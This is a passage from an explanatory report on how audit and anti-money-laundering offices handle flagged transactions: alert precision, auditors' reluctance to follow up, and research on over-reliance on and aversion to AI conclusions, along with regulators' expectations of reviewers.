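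The evidence for the model is suggestive. Takáts shows that FinCEN's fines for reporting failures rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. But the attacks of September 2001 changed much else about US law enforcement, so the timing cannot prove that excess reports caused the decline in prosecutions.

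Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks to account for general trends. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure helps up to a point, but it means that a growing number of reports does not by itself show that banks are crying wolf.

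### Money-laundering alerts today

According to FinCEN, US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN's civil penalties in fiscal year 2025 came to more than $1.3 billion. Verafin (2020), a software vendor, summarizes the six stages of reporting that FinCEN describes: a bank runs monitoring software, reviews the alerts, turns some of them into cases, reviews the cases, documents its decision and files a report if one is due. FinCEN's annual figures do not include the alerts that banks dismissed, so readers cannot calculate the monitoring software's precision from them.

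The amount of work those alerts require is also in dispute. BPI (2024), a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 15 of its members and estimated 21.41 hours of work per report filed, while FinCEN estimated 1.98. BPI divided the total hours of the staff involved by the number of reports, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that didn't result in a report. That is the right measure for judging a threshold, although the banks that supplied the figures would benefit from lighter rules.

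The number of useful reports is even harder to determine. FinCEN states that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in 2025 originated from a report under the bank-secrecy law, and that 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report. Anthony (2026), *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, by an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates the number of investigations at about 275 and compares it with the number of reports of every kind. But 21.5 million of those reports are *currency transaction reports*, which institutions must file for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anything looks suspicious. The 275 appears to count only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, so a fairer comparison is with the 4.8 million reports of that type. That is still only about one investigation for every 17,000 reports.

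This ratio is not the precision either, because a report can help an investigation that began elsewhere. At least one bank-secrecy filing was linked to the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened, and the FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to such filings. Some of the reports may have added little to those cases. GAO (2024) found that the government does not collect comprehensive data across law enforcement agencies, which makes it hard to know whether its efforts against financial crime work.

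The evidence that the threshold is too low is clearer for the currency reports. Institutions filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports, for instance by adjusting the threshold, without making the reports less useful to law enforcement.

### Remedies and their costs

An office that cannot investigate every flag can choose which to investigate first. **Ranking by expected loss** puts a 0.5% chance of a $1,000,000 fraud, worth $5,000, ahead of a 20% chance of a $5,000 fraud, worth $1,000. A tool that sorts by probability alone would reverse them. The amounts involved can differ widely in practice. In a set of US reports related to human smuggling, banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed about 3% of the reports but accounted for 61% of the dollars, according to *Fincen data shows how banks spot human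 smuggling* (Pape, 2026). Their reports involved about 50 times as much money on average as those from other institutions. However, ranking by expected loss requires scores that are accurate as probabilities, and dollars are a poor measure of the harm in a crime like smuggling. If false alarms do serious harm, the office should subtract *c* and (1 − *p*)*H* before it ranks the flags.

A **second-stage test** examines only the items that the first test flagged, so it can take more time and money per item. Suppose a language model reads the contract behind each of the 10,089 flags for $1 apiece, keeps 90% of the real ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the others. That leaves 81 real flags and 500 false ones, a precision of 14%. With *H* at $500, the net gain is about $3.8 million, compared with $3.0 million for the strict threshold alone. However, the second test discards nine real frauds that the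 medium threshold alone would have caught. The benefit also depends on the second test making different mistakes from the first. If it relied on the same warning signs and kept half of the false flags, the precision would be only 1.6%. In the *AuditCopilot* test, only one of three small models worked well in this role.

**Grouping related flags** saves time when many have the same cause. If a scheduled weekend booking run produces 2,000 flags, one explanation may account for all of them. Grouping can also reveal problems that no single item shows. Takáts gives the example of money launderers who split a large cash deposit into several just below the $10,000 reporting limit. But an investigator who closes a large, mostly innocent group as a whole can miss a fraud inside it. Groups can also be too broad to be useful. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined currency reports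 on unrelated people gave them no useful information.

The first three remedies cover only flagged items. To estimate false negatives, the office needs **random checks of unflagged items**. The IRS similarly audits a random sample of tax returns, chosen by characteristics such as self-employment, to estimate part of the gap between tax owed and tax paid on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts that gap at 15% for 2014 to 2016. When problems are that common, a modest sample will include many of them.

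Random checks are much less informative when fraud is rare. At the medium threshold, the 989,911 unflagged entries in the example contain 10 frauds, so a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. If the sample contains none, the office can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3,000 frauds remain. It can find more of them by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. The entries between the loose and medium thresholds contain 8 of the 10 missed frauds, and a random check there is about 20 times as likely to find one as a check across all unflagged entries. The office must then weight the results to account for how heavily it sampled each group. It must also keep checking some entries with low scores, since the tool may give a new kind of fraud a low score.

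## Getting the flags investigated

Flags expose fraud only if someone investigates them. Suppose a tool flags 90% of the frauds in a ledger, but auditors investigate only half of the flags and pick them no better than at random. They will find at most 45% of the frauds, even though tests of the tool show a detection rate of 90%.

Auditors do not always have to check every flag in full. In its guidance on automated tools, the IAASB (2023), an international board that sets auditing standards, expects auditors to investigate the exceptions a tool finds. It lets them test only a sample further if the sample gives a reasonable basis for conclusions about all the exceptions. This works well when many flags have the same cause, but it is a poor way to find rare fraud. At the medium threshold in the earlier example, 90 of 10,089 flags pointed to real fraud, so a random sample of 100 flags has a 41%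 chance of containing none.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Audit researchers distinguish *skeptical judgment*, which is recognizing that something may be wrong, from *skeptical action*, which is doing something about it. *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (Mays Business School, 2025) covers research by Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield on this difference. Software that raises flags helps mainly with judgment, while action often requires a person to ask the auditee awkward questions.

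Young auditors seem to find it hard to follow up on their suspicions. The University of Florida (2025) reports research in which they noticed when a client's managers were uncooperative and found it suspicious, but were anxious about pursuing it. In an experiment, experienced client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. They correctly expected that this would discourage the auditor, even though it looked suspicious.

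### Why investigating can hurt an auditor's career

Investigating a flag takes an auditor hours, may annoy the client and usually turns up nothing. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2022) uses the term *costly skepticism* for follow-up that was appropriate and cost money but found no misstatement. Of the auditors in the paper's main experiment, 26% had never found a material misstatement.

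Audit firms judge staff largely on whether they keep to the time budget. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel et al., 2016) found that supervisors penalized costly skepticism even when they agreed it was appropriate. Junior auditors knew that supervisors would react this way, and getting the supervisor's approval beforehand did not solve the problem. In a 2019 replication, Brazel and other colleagues tried to reduce the effect and failed.

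These incentives can conflict with a firm's reasons for setting a loose threshold. The junior auditor who has to work through the extra flags will probably go over budget by investigating them, and there is only a small chance that someone will later discover a missed fraud. If staff ignore a flag and miss a fraud, the firm may be worse off than if it had never seen the flag, because inspectors and courts can point to the ignored warning.

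An obvious remedy is to reward skepticism even when it finds nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this with 112 auditors with an average of about three years' experience. The auditors read a scenario in which they had already done extra work on a client's depreciation figures, found nothing, caused friction with the client and gone over budget. Half read that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations". The others read that it was rated "Met Expectations", which auditors do not regard as a reward.

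They then examined a sporting-goods business whose sales had grown by 9%, while measures such as the number of customers and employees had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the group. A company that reports higher sales with far fewer customers may be inventing some of those sales.

Among the unrewarded auditors, 35% wanted to investigate the mildest warning sign and 70% the most severe. Among the rewarded auditors, the share hardly varied with severity, and only 44% wanted to investigate the most severe sign. They recognized that the figures did not fit, but were less willing to act or to tell their manager. The researchers attribute this to auditors seeing the reward as a stroke of luck and not wanting to risk it by going over budget again.

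The evidence that the reward backfired is weaker than it looks. With all three severity levels combined, rewarded and unrewarded auditors were about equally likely to want more work. Each of the six groups had only about 18 people, so the gap between 70% and 44% is about five auditors.

*Challenges of encouraging skepticism in financial statement auditors* (2021) summarizes two further experiments, which suggest that consistency matters. In one, with 36 auditors and 52 graduate students, the reward again discouraged the auditors but encouraged the students, who were not surprised to receive it, which fits the idea that auditors learn at work to distrust such rewards. In the other, with 71 accounting students, those who had read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism identified and investigated more red flags, though students have not yet had years of experience with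 supervisors who do the opposite.

### How false positives discourage follow-up

In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) tested consistent rewards on practising auditors and varied how often the tool's flags were false positives. Auditors were less skeptical when false positives were more common. Consistent rewards made them more skeptical, but not when false positives were common and further investigation was therefore less likely to find a misstatement.

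Rewards alone therefore may not make up for an imprecise tool. The abstract gives only the direction of these effects, not their size or the rates of false positives, so an office cannot use it to determine how precise its tool must be. McCallen (2026), one of the four researchers, lists the study as in preparation for a third round of journal review.

Ignoring an imprecise tool can be sensible, but one auditor's experience is a poor basis for deciding when to do so. If false alarms harm nobody, the average flag at the medium threshold is well worth investigating. Yet an auditor who checked 50 of those flags would have a 64% chance of finding no fraud. An auditor who found none could reasonably conclude that the tool is useless, even though the office gains, on average, from 50 checks.

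Experience may also make auditors too reluctant to suspect fraud. According to the University of Illinois, the researchers Jessen Hobson and Mark Peecher believe that very experienced auditors have learned to avoid raising false alarms and do so subconsciously.

An office should therefore consider how many flags auditors will investigate when it sets the threshold. In the earlier example, the tool flags 90 frauds at the medium threshold and 70 at the strict one. Suppose auditors investigate 60% of the flags at the strict threshold but only 40% at the medium one, because so many more are false. They would find 42 frauds at the strict threshold and 36 at the medium one. Auditors find more fraud at the medium threshold only if their follow-up rate there is at least 78% of the rate at the strict one.

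### Tests that somebody else built

Follow-up also seems to depend on who made the test. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) gave 173 Dutch auditors a hypothetical company to examine. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the study in September 2025.

Most of the auditors received five charts. Four of them fitted the company's reported growth in sales, but the fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as the number of employees. All the auditors with charts saw the same five, and the researchers varied only the story of where the charts came from:

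- One group took part in building the charts. They wrote down what data they would use, read that they had spent many hours on the work, and made one chart themselves, which contained no warning sign.
- Another group inherited the charts from a colleague called Sam.
- A third group inherited them with a memo on how Sam had chosen and checked the data and how many hours it had taken. Some of this group also had to imagine being Sam, but this made no difference, so the researchers combined their results with those of the others.

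| Group | Wanted more testing | Would pursue or report the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Built the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The right-hand column counts auditors who specifically mentioned the warning sign as something to test, ask the client about or report to their manager.

The gap between 54% and 26% is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. With about 35 people in each of these two groups, the true difference could be from about 6 to 50 percentage points. The corresponding gap in the right-hand column, between 37% and 21%, is weaker evidence of a real difference.

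The memo clearly increased the share of participants who would pursue or report the warning sign, but the rise from 26% to 34% in those who wanted more testing could easily be due to chance. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* quotes Brazel calling the 34% "substantially better", which is more than that comparison supports.

Another group received the same data without any charts, and 53% of them would pursue or report the warning sign. On this measure, inheriting the charts was worse than having none, although the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they wanted more testing. The group without charts spent 42% more time on the data than those who had built charts, and opened the raw figures 73% more often.

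The groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the warning sign or how much they trusted the charts. The auditors who inherited the charts seem to have been equally informed and equally suspicious, but less inclined to act.

### Psychological ownership

Li and colleagues explain this with *psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is "mine" whether or not it legally is. Earlier research attributes this feeling to control over the thing, close knowledge of it, and the time and effort put into it. People who feel that a test is theirs may feel responsible for dealing with what it finds. Someone who inherits a test has little control over it and has put no work into it, but a memo can still give them knowledge of it.

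The researchers asked participants how much they felt they owned the charts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.7 for those who had built them and 3.6 for those who had inherited them. The researchers then ran a *mediation analysis*, which checks whether a treatment changes an intermediate factor and whether that factor predicts the outcome. Participants who had built the charts tended to feel more ownership, and those who felt more ownership tended to do more testing, which fit the researchers' explanation.

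This support is modest because the researchers assigned the charts at random but could not assign the feeling of ownership, which they measured after the auditors had made their decision. Choosing to pursue the warning sign might have made auditors feel more attached to the charts. The auditors who had built charts had also read that they had spent many hours on them, and may have wanted to justify that time.

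The ownership explanation is weaker still for the memo. In the 2023 paper, the memo did not significantly increase testing through ownership across the whole group, although Li and colleagues write in the journal version's abstract that the mediation evidence suggests ownership is behind both effects.

The 2023 paper suggests that the memo works mainly for empathetic people, who can put themselves in Sam's place. Among auditors with high empathy scores, 55% of those with the memo would pursue or report the warning sign, against 11% of those without it. Among the others, the figures were 38% with the memo and 33% without. But the 11% represents only about two people. If empathy were the reason, telling auditors to imagine being Sam should also have helped, and it did not.

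### If every test comes from a model or a central team

The auditors in the experiment said they inherited 38% of the analytics they used in practice. That share could approach 100% if a central team runs a language model over every client's records and sends the flags to local auditors. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, so its effect on follow-up can only be inferred.

By a rough calculation, if auditors always followed up 54% of the flags from their own tests and 26% of the others, replacing their tests with a central tool would cut the overall follow-up rate from about 43% to 26%. If the central tool flagged 90% of frauds, auditors would then investigate 23% of all frauds. With a cruder test that they built themselves, they would investigate 32%, even if it flagged only 60%.

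Follow-up rates in real audits will be different. Each participant made one decision about an imaginary company, with the budget nearly used up and a deadline approaching, which made follow-up harder to justify. In a real audit, a manager might ask about the flag the next day, which would encourage follow-up, or 500 more flags might be waiting, which would discourage it. Everyone with charts saw the same warning sign, and no group saw innocent figures, so the experiment cannot show whether auditors who built their charts were better at recognizing which problems deserve attention or just more willing to do extra work.

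A language model could also help. Li and colleagues suggest that AI might screen out false positives, which would give auditors more reason to take the remaining flags seriously. If a model also does the first reading of the documents behind a flag, the auditor loses less time when the flag turns out to be false.

A memo may not work as well for a model's test as it did for Sam's. If Sam's memo helped because auditors understood the test better, a description of the model's data and known errors could have the same effect. But if it helped because they sympathized with a colleague's hard work, a model has no obvious equivalent.

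Involving local auditors in the design may be more promising, and it need not take long. The auditors who "built" the charts in the experiment only answered a few questions and made one chart. Before the model runs, a central team could ask the local auditors which records to include and which warning signs matter for their client. This might make the auditors feel responsible for the results, and it would let the team use what they know about the client. Nobody tested this approach in these experiments, and people who helped design a test might be slower to admit that it works badly.

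NC State's *Study* (2026) reports that managers question the solo work of senior auditors with a history of consulting analytics specialists. Auditors who depend on a central team might therefore find it harder to persuade a manager when they pursue something alone.

### What an organization can measure

An organization does not have to rely on these experiments, because it can record what its own staff do with flags.

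The **share of flags opened** is the easiest measure. The office should calculate it separately for each tool, team and time of year, and check whether it falls after the threshold changes. But staff can open 50 flags and close them all within ten minutes, so a high share does not prove that anyone investigated them.

The time spent per flag helps to detect auditors closing flags without checking them. If comparing an invoice with its delivery note takes ten minutes and auditors close half of the flags within 30 seconds, they cannot be comparing the documents for every flag. Some quick closures are legitimate, for instance when one explanation covers a whole group, so the office should count group closures separately. It should not set a target for minutes per flag, because staff could meet it by leaving files open.

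Staff who dismiss a flag should record the reason and cite the document that supports it. "The client explained it" is much weaker than a reference to the contract clause that allows the booking. The list of reasons should also include "no time", and staff must be able to choose it without being punished, or the records won't show how often flags are dismissed for lack of time. Experienced auditors can reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed flags to see how many were real.

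The office can also check whether it penalizes auditors for justified investigations that find nothing, by comparing their performance ratings with those of auditors whose justified investigations found something. If it does, it could have a supervisor judge, before learning the result, whether a flag deserved investigation, or it could give flag investigations their own time budget. Neither remedy has the experimental support that consistent rewards have.

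**Planted problems** show where real ones would get lost. The office adds realistic errors to live files and follows each one until an auditor reports or dismisses it. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Stage | Planted problems remaining (of 40) | Possible reason for losses at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The tool raises a flag | 36 | The tool is weak or the threshold too strict |
| An auditor opens the flag | 27 | There are too many flags |
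| The auditor checks the documents | 18 | Time is short or an easy explanation is available |
| The auditor tells a manager | 10 | The auditor fears a budget overrun or a conflict with the client |

Here the tool misses 4 of the 40 planted problems and people drop another 26, so a better tool would not help much. With so few problems, the true share that reaches a manager could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, but people clearly account for most of the losses.

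A small team outside the audit must keep the list of planted problems, step in before anyone confronts the client about one, and remove them all before the auditors form their opinion. Staff should know that the office plants problems, but not where or when. Knowing this may make them more careful, and the results would then overstate how well they followed up flags before the programme began.

The office can use the same records to test remedies on real work. It could attach a memo to a random half of the flags and compare the share that auditors investigate with and without the memo. To reliably distinguish a follow-up rate of 34% from one of 26%, it would need about 500 flags in each half, and more if the same few auditors handle most of them.

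## Reviewing what the model concludes

A language model that reads the documents for a flagged transaction can also draft a conclusion, for example that a December booking is correct because the contract transfers the goods once the seller has packed them. The auditor who must accept or reject the draft may trust it too much (over-reliance) or too little because a machine wrote it (algorithm aversion). Regulators worry more about over-reliance, although experiments on auditors have produced better evidence of algorithm aversion.

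*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on two forms of over-reliance, accepting a tool's wrong advice and missing problems that the tool did not mention. An auditor makes the second mistake by treating a contract as harmless because the model's summary contains nothing alarming.

### When review improves the result

Suppose a model draws 1,000 conclusions and 900 of them are right. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones but also overturns 45 (5%) of the right ones. That leaves 895 right conclusions, five fewer than the model produced alone.

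Let *a* be the share of the model's conclusions that are right, *k* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Review increases the number of right conclusions only if:

(1 − *a*)*k* > *ao*

If the model is right 90% of the time, *k* has to be more than nine times *o*. At 98%, it has to be more than 49 times *o*, so a reviewer who overturns more than about 2% of the right conclusions does net damage even if they catch every error. Aversion therefore does more harm as models improve.

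This count treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not. A reviewer who introduces errors into 45 routine conclusions but stops one false accusation of fraud may still be worth having. The office has to decide which errors matter most before it can judge whether its reviewers help.

### Auditors who discount AI evidence

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors treat the same evidence differently when it comes from an AI system. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the design and the amounts. In the study, 170 senior auditors from the four largest audit firms, with about four years' experience on average, judged how much a fictional bank should set aside for loans that borrowers would not repay. Setting aside too little overstates profit, and evidence from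 the auditors' own firm suggested that the bank's profit was overstated by $28 million.

The dispute was over the value of the property securing the loans. The firm had used three price indices to update old valuations, while the bank had used only the two most optimistic ones. Half of the auditors read that the firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and the other half read that it came from the firm's AI system, Amadeus. The method, the report and the firm's endorsement were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied whether the bank had updated its values by applying market data uniformly or by relying on the judgement of its loan staff.

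| How the bank updated its values | Average adjustment, evidence from human specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgement of loan staff | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank had used market data, auditors whose opposing evidence came from AI proposed adjustments 43% smaller than auditors whose opposing evidence came from a human. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgement, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when it rested on market data, whether the opposing evidence came from AI or a human, but this reduced their adjustments only when the opposing evidence came from AI. This is worrying because a client can make a biased estimate look objective by choosing which market data to use.

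The experiment had no correct answer, so it does not show whether the auditors gave the AI too little weight or the specialists too much. It does show that the label alone changed the proposed adjustment by $8.6 million. The finding that aversion depends on the client's method is less certain. The researchers excluded 29 people who gave wrong answers about the case they had just read, and this finding was not statistically significant when all 199 participants were included. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, and the paper predates ChatGPT, so auditors today may react differently.

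How a firm describes its system may also affect how much weight auditors give it. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, gave 100 auditors the case of an oil and gas company that had written $13.2 million off the value of a patent. The audit firm's valuation system indicated a further write-off of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the system could learn from new data, and others that its rules were fixed.

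The patent's value depended on future gas prices. When price forecasts varied widely, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.6 million with the learning system and $5.0 million with the fixed one. When forecasts varied less, the figures were $5.7 million and $6.7 million, a difference that chance could easily explain. The first gap is also weak evidence, because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance even on a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction. A second experiment, with 145 people who had business degrees, found the same preference for learning systems under uncertainty.

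No group in these experiments received a human specialist's estimate, so the results show which kind of algorithm people prefer but cannot show that aversion to algorithms disappears. The preference may also be unwise. The researchers described the two systems as equally well tested, but a system that keeps changing needs more retesting than a fixed one.

Some aversion to AI may be self-protection. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues argue in *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025) that firms' enthusiasm for digital skills makes experienced auditors feel inadequate, and that these auditors cope by belittling advice that relies on AI. Their summary, *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026), describes how they tested this. Auditors ranked their professional skills, usually putting data analytics and IT near the bottom, and then wrote about either their weakest or their strongest.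 After that, the auditors assessed a client's overly favourable valuation with advice from a specialist, who always made the same criticisms but relied on AI more in some cases than in others.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist was less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skills did neither. According to the University of Illinois, a second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had thought about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group.

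A short writing exercise is an easy way to make auditors less defensive, but it could also make them accept bad advice more readily. These experiments did not test for that, since all the advice in them was good.

### Do reviewers accept wrong answers?

The same limitation helps to explain why aversion is better documented than over-reliance among auditors. Over-reliance shows most clearly when the tool is wrong, but in all of these experiments the researchers presented the AI's evidence as reliable, so an auditor who relied on it completely would have looked like a good reviewer.

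One study of auditors points to over-reliance on automated tools. In the working paper *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, Peters (2022) predicted that auditors would use cues from these tools instead of looking for information themselves, and would become less skeptical as a result. The findings fit the prediction. Most of the other evidence on over-reliance comes from people outside auditing.

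The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites a trial with 2,784 participants as evidence of over-reliance on AI. In the trial, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked online workers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports, a task close to a junior auditor's work. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", although the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

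Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The safety report includes the errors they let through but not their accuracy. The trial also had no group that believed the figures came from a person. People may be just as reluctant to correct a colleague when it means extra work, so the result is better evidence of how effort affects reviewing than of how people treat AI.

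Review software often makes one answer easier than the other. If accepting a model's conclusion takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, busy staff will accept too much. Requiring an explanation only for acceptance has the opposite effect. Asking for a short reason and a document reference in both cases would remove most of this imbalance.

The kind of error affected detection far more than the extra work did. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no meaningful difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain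 the difference.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that directly compared AI and human errors. Each teacher saw a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

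When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.5 points. For lenient marks, it made no clear difference whether teachers thought the mark came from a colleague or an AI.

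The effect of the AI label was smaller than the teachers' general failure to correct errors. Teachers in both groups had the fair mark practically in front of them, yet on average they corrected only about half of the three-point error. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers trust a strict AI because it seems competent. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because teachers rated the human marker as more able than the AI whether the marking was harsh or lenient.

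In an audit, an overly harsh conclusion is a false positive that harms an innocent auditee. If auditors behaved like these teachers, they would be slower to clear an auditee wrongly accused by a model than one wrongly accused by a colleague. Yet the auditors in the bank experiment did the opposite and gave way to the client when the criticism came from AI, possibly because the bank's managers had a rival figure and wanted to keep it, while nobody spoke up for the student. A reviewer's bias may therefore depend on who is arguing back, though neither experiment varied this.

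It is also unclear how far results from online workers apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fit their work, and where studies with such experts did find over-reliance, it was much weaker. Many of the others used online workers with little reason to take care. This makes severe over-reliance among auditors less likely, but an auditor with 200 drafts to approve at the end of a long day may behave more like an online worker than like an expert in a laboratory.

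### Losing the skills to review

Reviewers also need to know the work well enough to recognize a mistake. Auditors traditionally learn by doing simple tasks early in their careers, and these are the tasks that firms are most likely to automate. Even if today's reviewers are good, their successors may never have done the work they review.

Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, expect a more immediate effect. They argue that auditors who hand a task to generative AI feel less in control and less competent, and have less contact with colleagues, and that this lowers their motivation. If so, their judgement could get worse even on later tasks they do themselves.

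The research proposal describes two experiments to test this. In the first, junior auditors either work on a bank's allowance for loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it. They then answer questions about their motivation and solve puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the second, more senior auditors go on to a separate audit task, and some of them first rank what they enjoy about their work, to see whether this restores their motivation. The proposal contains no results, so the effect on later judgement remains a hypothesis.

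*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a 2023 case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes how staff at an accounting firm lost skills over a longer period. For years, the firm had let software handle the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. As staff came to rely on the software, they paid less attention to how it worked and checked its results less carefully. This weakened their skills, which made them rely on it even more. Neither they nor their managers had to face the loss until the firm stopped using the software and staff struggled to do the work themselves.

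A single case cannot show how common this is, and losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more, as with adding up a ledger by hand. It becomes dangerous when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand. They might still notice swapped digits in a model's draft but would probably miss a misapplied accounting rule, the kind of error that participants in the greenhouse-gas trial rarely caught.

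An office could guard against this by having staff review a small share of files without the model. If it chose these files at random and ran the model on them separately, it could also compare the results to keep measuring the model's error rate. However, staff would spend time on work that the model could do faster.

### What regulators expect of the reviewer

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, gives the most detailed advice on reviewing a model's work. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the teams in audit firms that develop AI tools. The FRC says reviewers should be able to spot likely errors, which may require a specialist. They should consider whether the output is complete, accurate, and consistent both with itself and with what they know about the client. They should also be aware of automation bias, or over-reliance, and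 may need to form their own view to compare with the model's.

The FRC allows a firm to review a tool's output less if the tool did well in testing or if other audit work covers the same risk. In one of its examples, a model summarizes the minutes of a client's board meetings and cites the passage behind each point. The auditor still has to read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate, but the summary helps the auditor concentrate on the important parts.

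In the second example, a model reads the client's sales contracts and scores them for risk, and auditors test those that score above a threshold. No human checks each score. The model can pass a case to an auditor when it is uncertain, but the FRC warns that models tend to sound confident even when they are wrong. Auditors must watch for signs that the model has sorted the contracts badly, but they look closely only at those it selected, so they could easily miss a risky contract with a low score. Random checks of low-scoring contracts would provide some protection.

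The FRC also mentions the erosion of knowledge and expertise, but it classes this as a risk to the organization and considers only risks to the quality of individual audits. The two kinds of risk are hard to separate for long, because the guidance depends on competent reviewers, and a firm that loses its expertise will run out of them.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board amended its standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis of electronic data. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use software to select items for investigation must determine whether those items indicate misstatements or weak controls. An analysis used for several purposes must meet the requirements for each. These rules concern data analysis in general and do not set a separate standard for reviewing a model's written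 conclusions.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the act names. But a reviewer who rejects sound advice because it came from a machine can do just as much harm.

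### Remedies for both errors

The easiest remedy is to make reviewers aware of the problem, and some evidence suggests it helps. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of a biased AI. Of those warned that the AI could be wrong, 93% reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others. The warning also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the experiment with teachers, doubts that a general warning is enough. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she argues that teachers need to see "specifically how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". An audit firm could train reviewers on errors its own model has made. However, a warning that only stresses the model's mistakes could increase aversion to the model.

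Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier research outside auditing found this reduces over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) builds a procedure for accountants around the idea. The accountant makes an estimate, sees the model's answer with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and writes a conclusion that explains which advice they accepted or rejected.

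They have not tested whether accountants make better decisions this way, and they warn that people may cling to a mistaken first estimate. That risk is serious in auditing, where the best-documented error is aversion to algorithmic advice. The procedure also takes time, since the reviewer has to do part of the work the model was meant to save. It makes most sense for a few important judgements, such as whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans. For these, a firm could also ask the reviewer to explain any large gap that remains between their final figure and the model's.

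For the many smaller conclusions, making the evidence quick to check is more practical. An explanation alone can make over-reliance worse, because a fluent argument persuades people whether or not it is true. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A link to a 60-page contract meets this condition only if it leads to the exact clause. Huang, Xiao and Wang had this problem when they used search software to find 18 figures in 1,406 pages of banks' annual reports. The right page was always among the top three results, but someone still had to find the right cell in the table and confirm that it held the figure.

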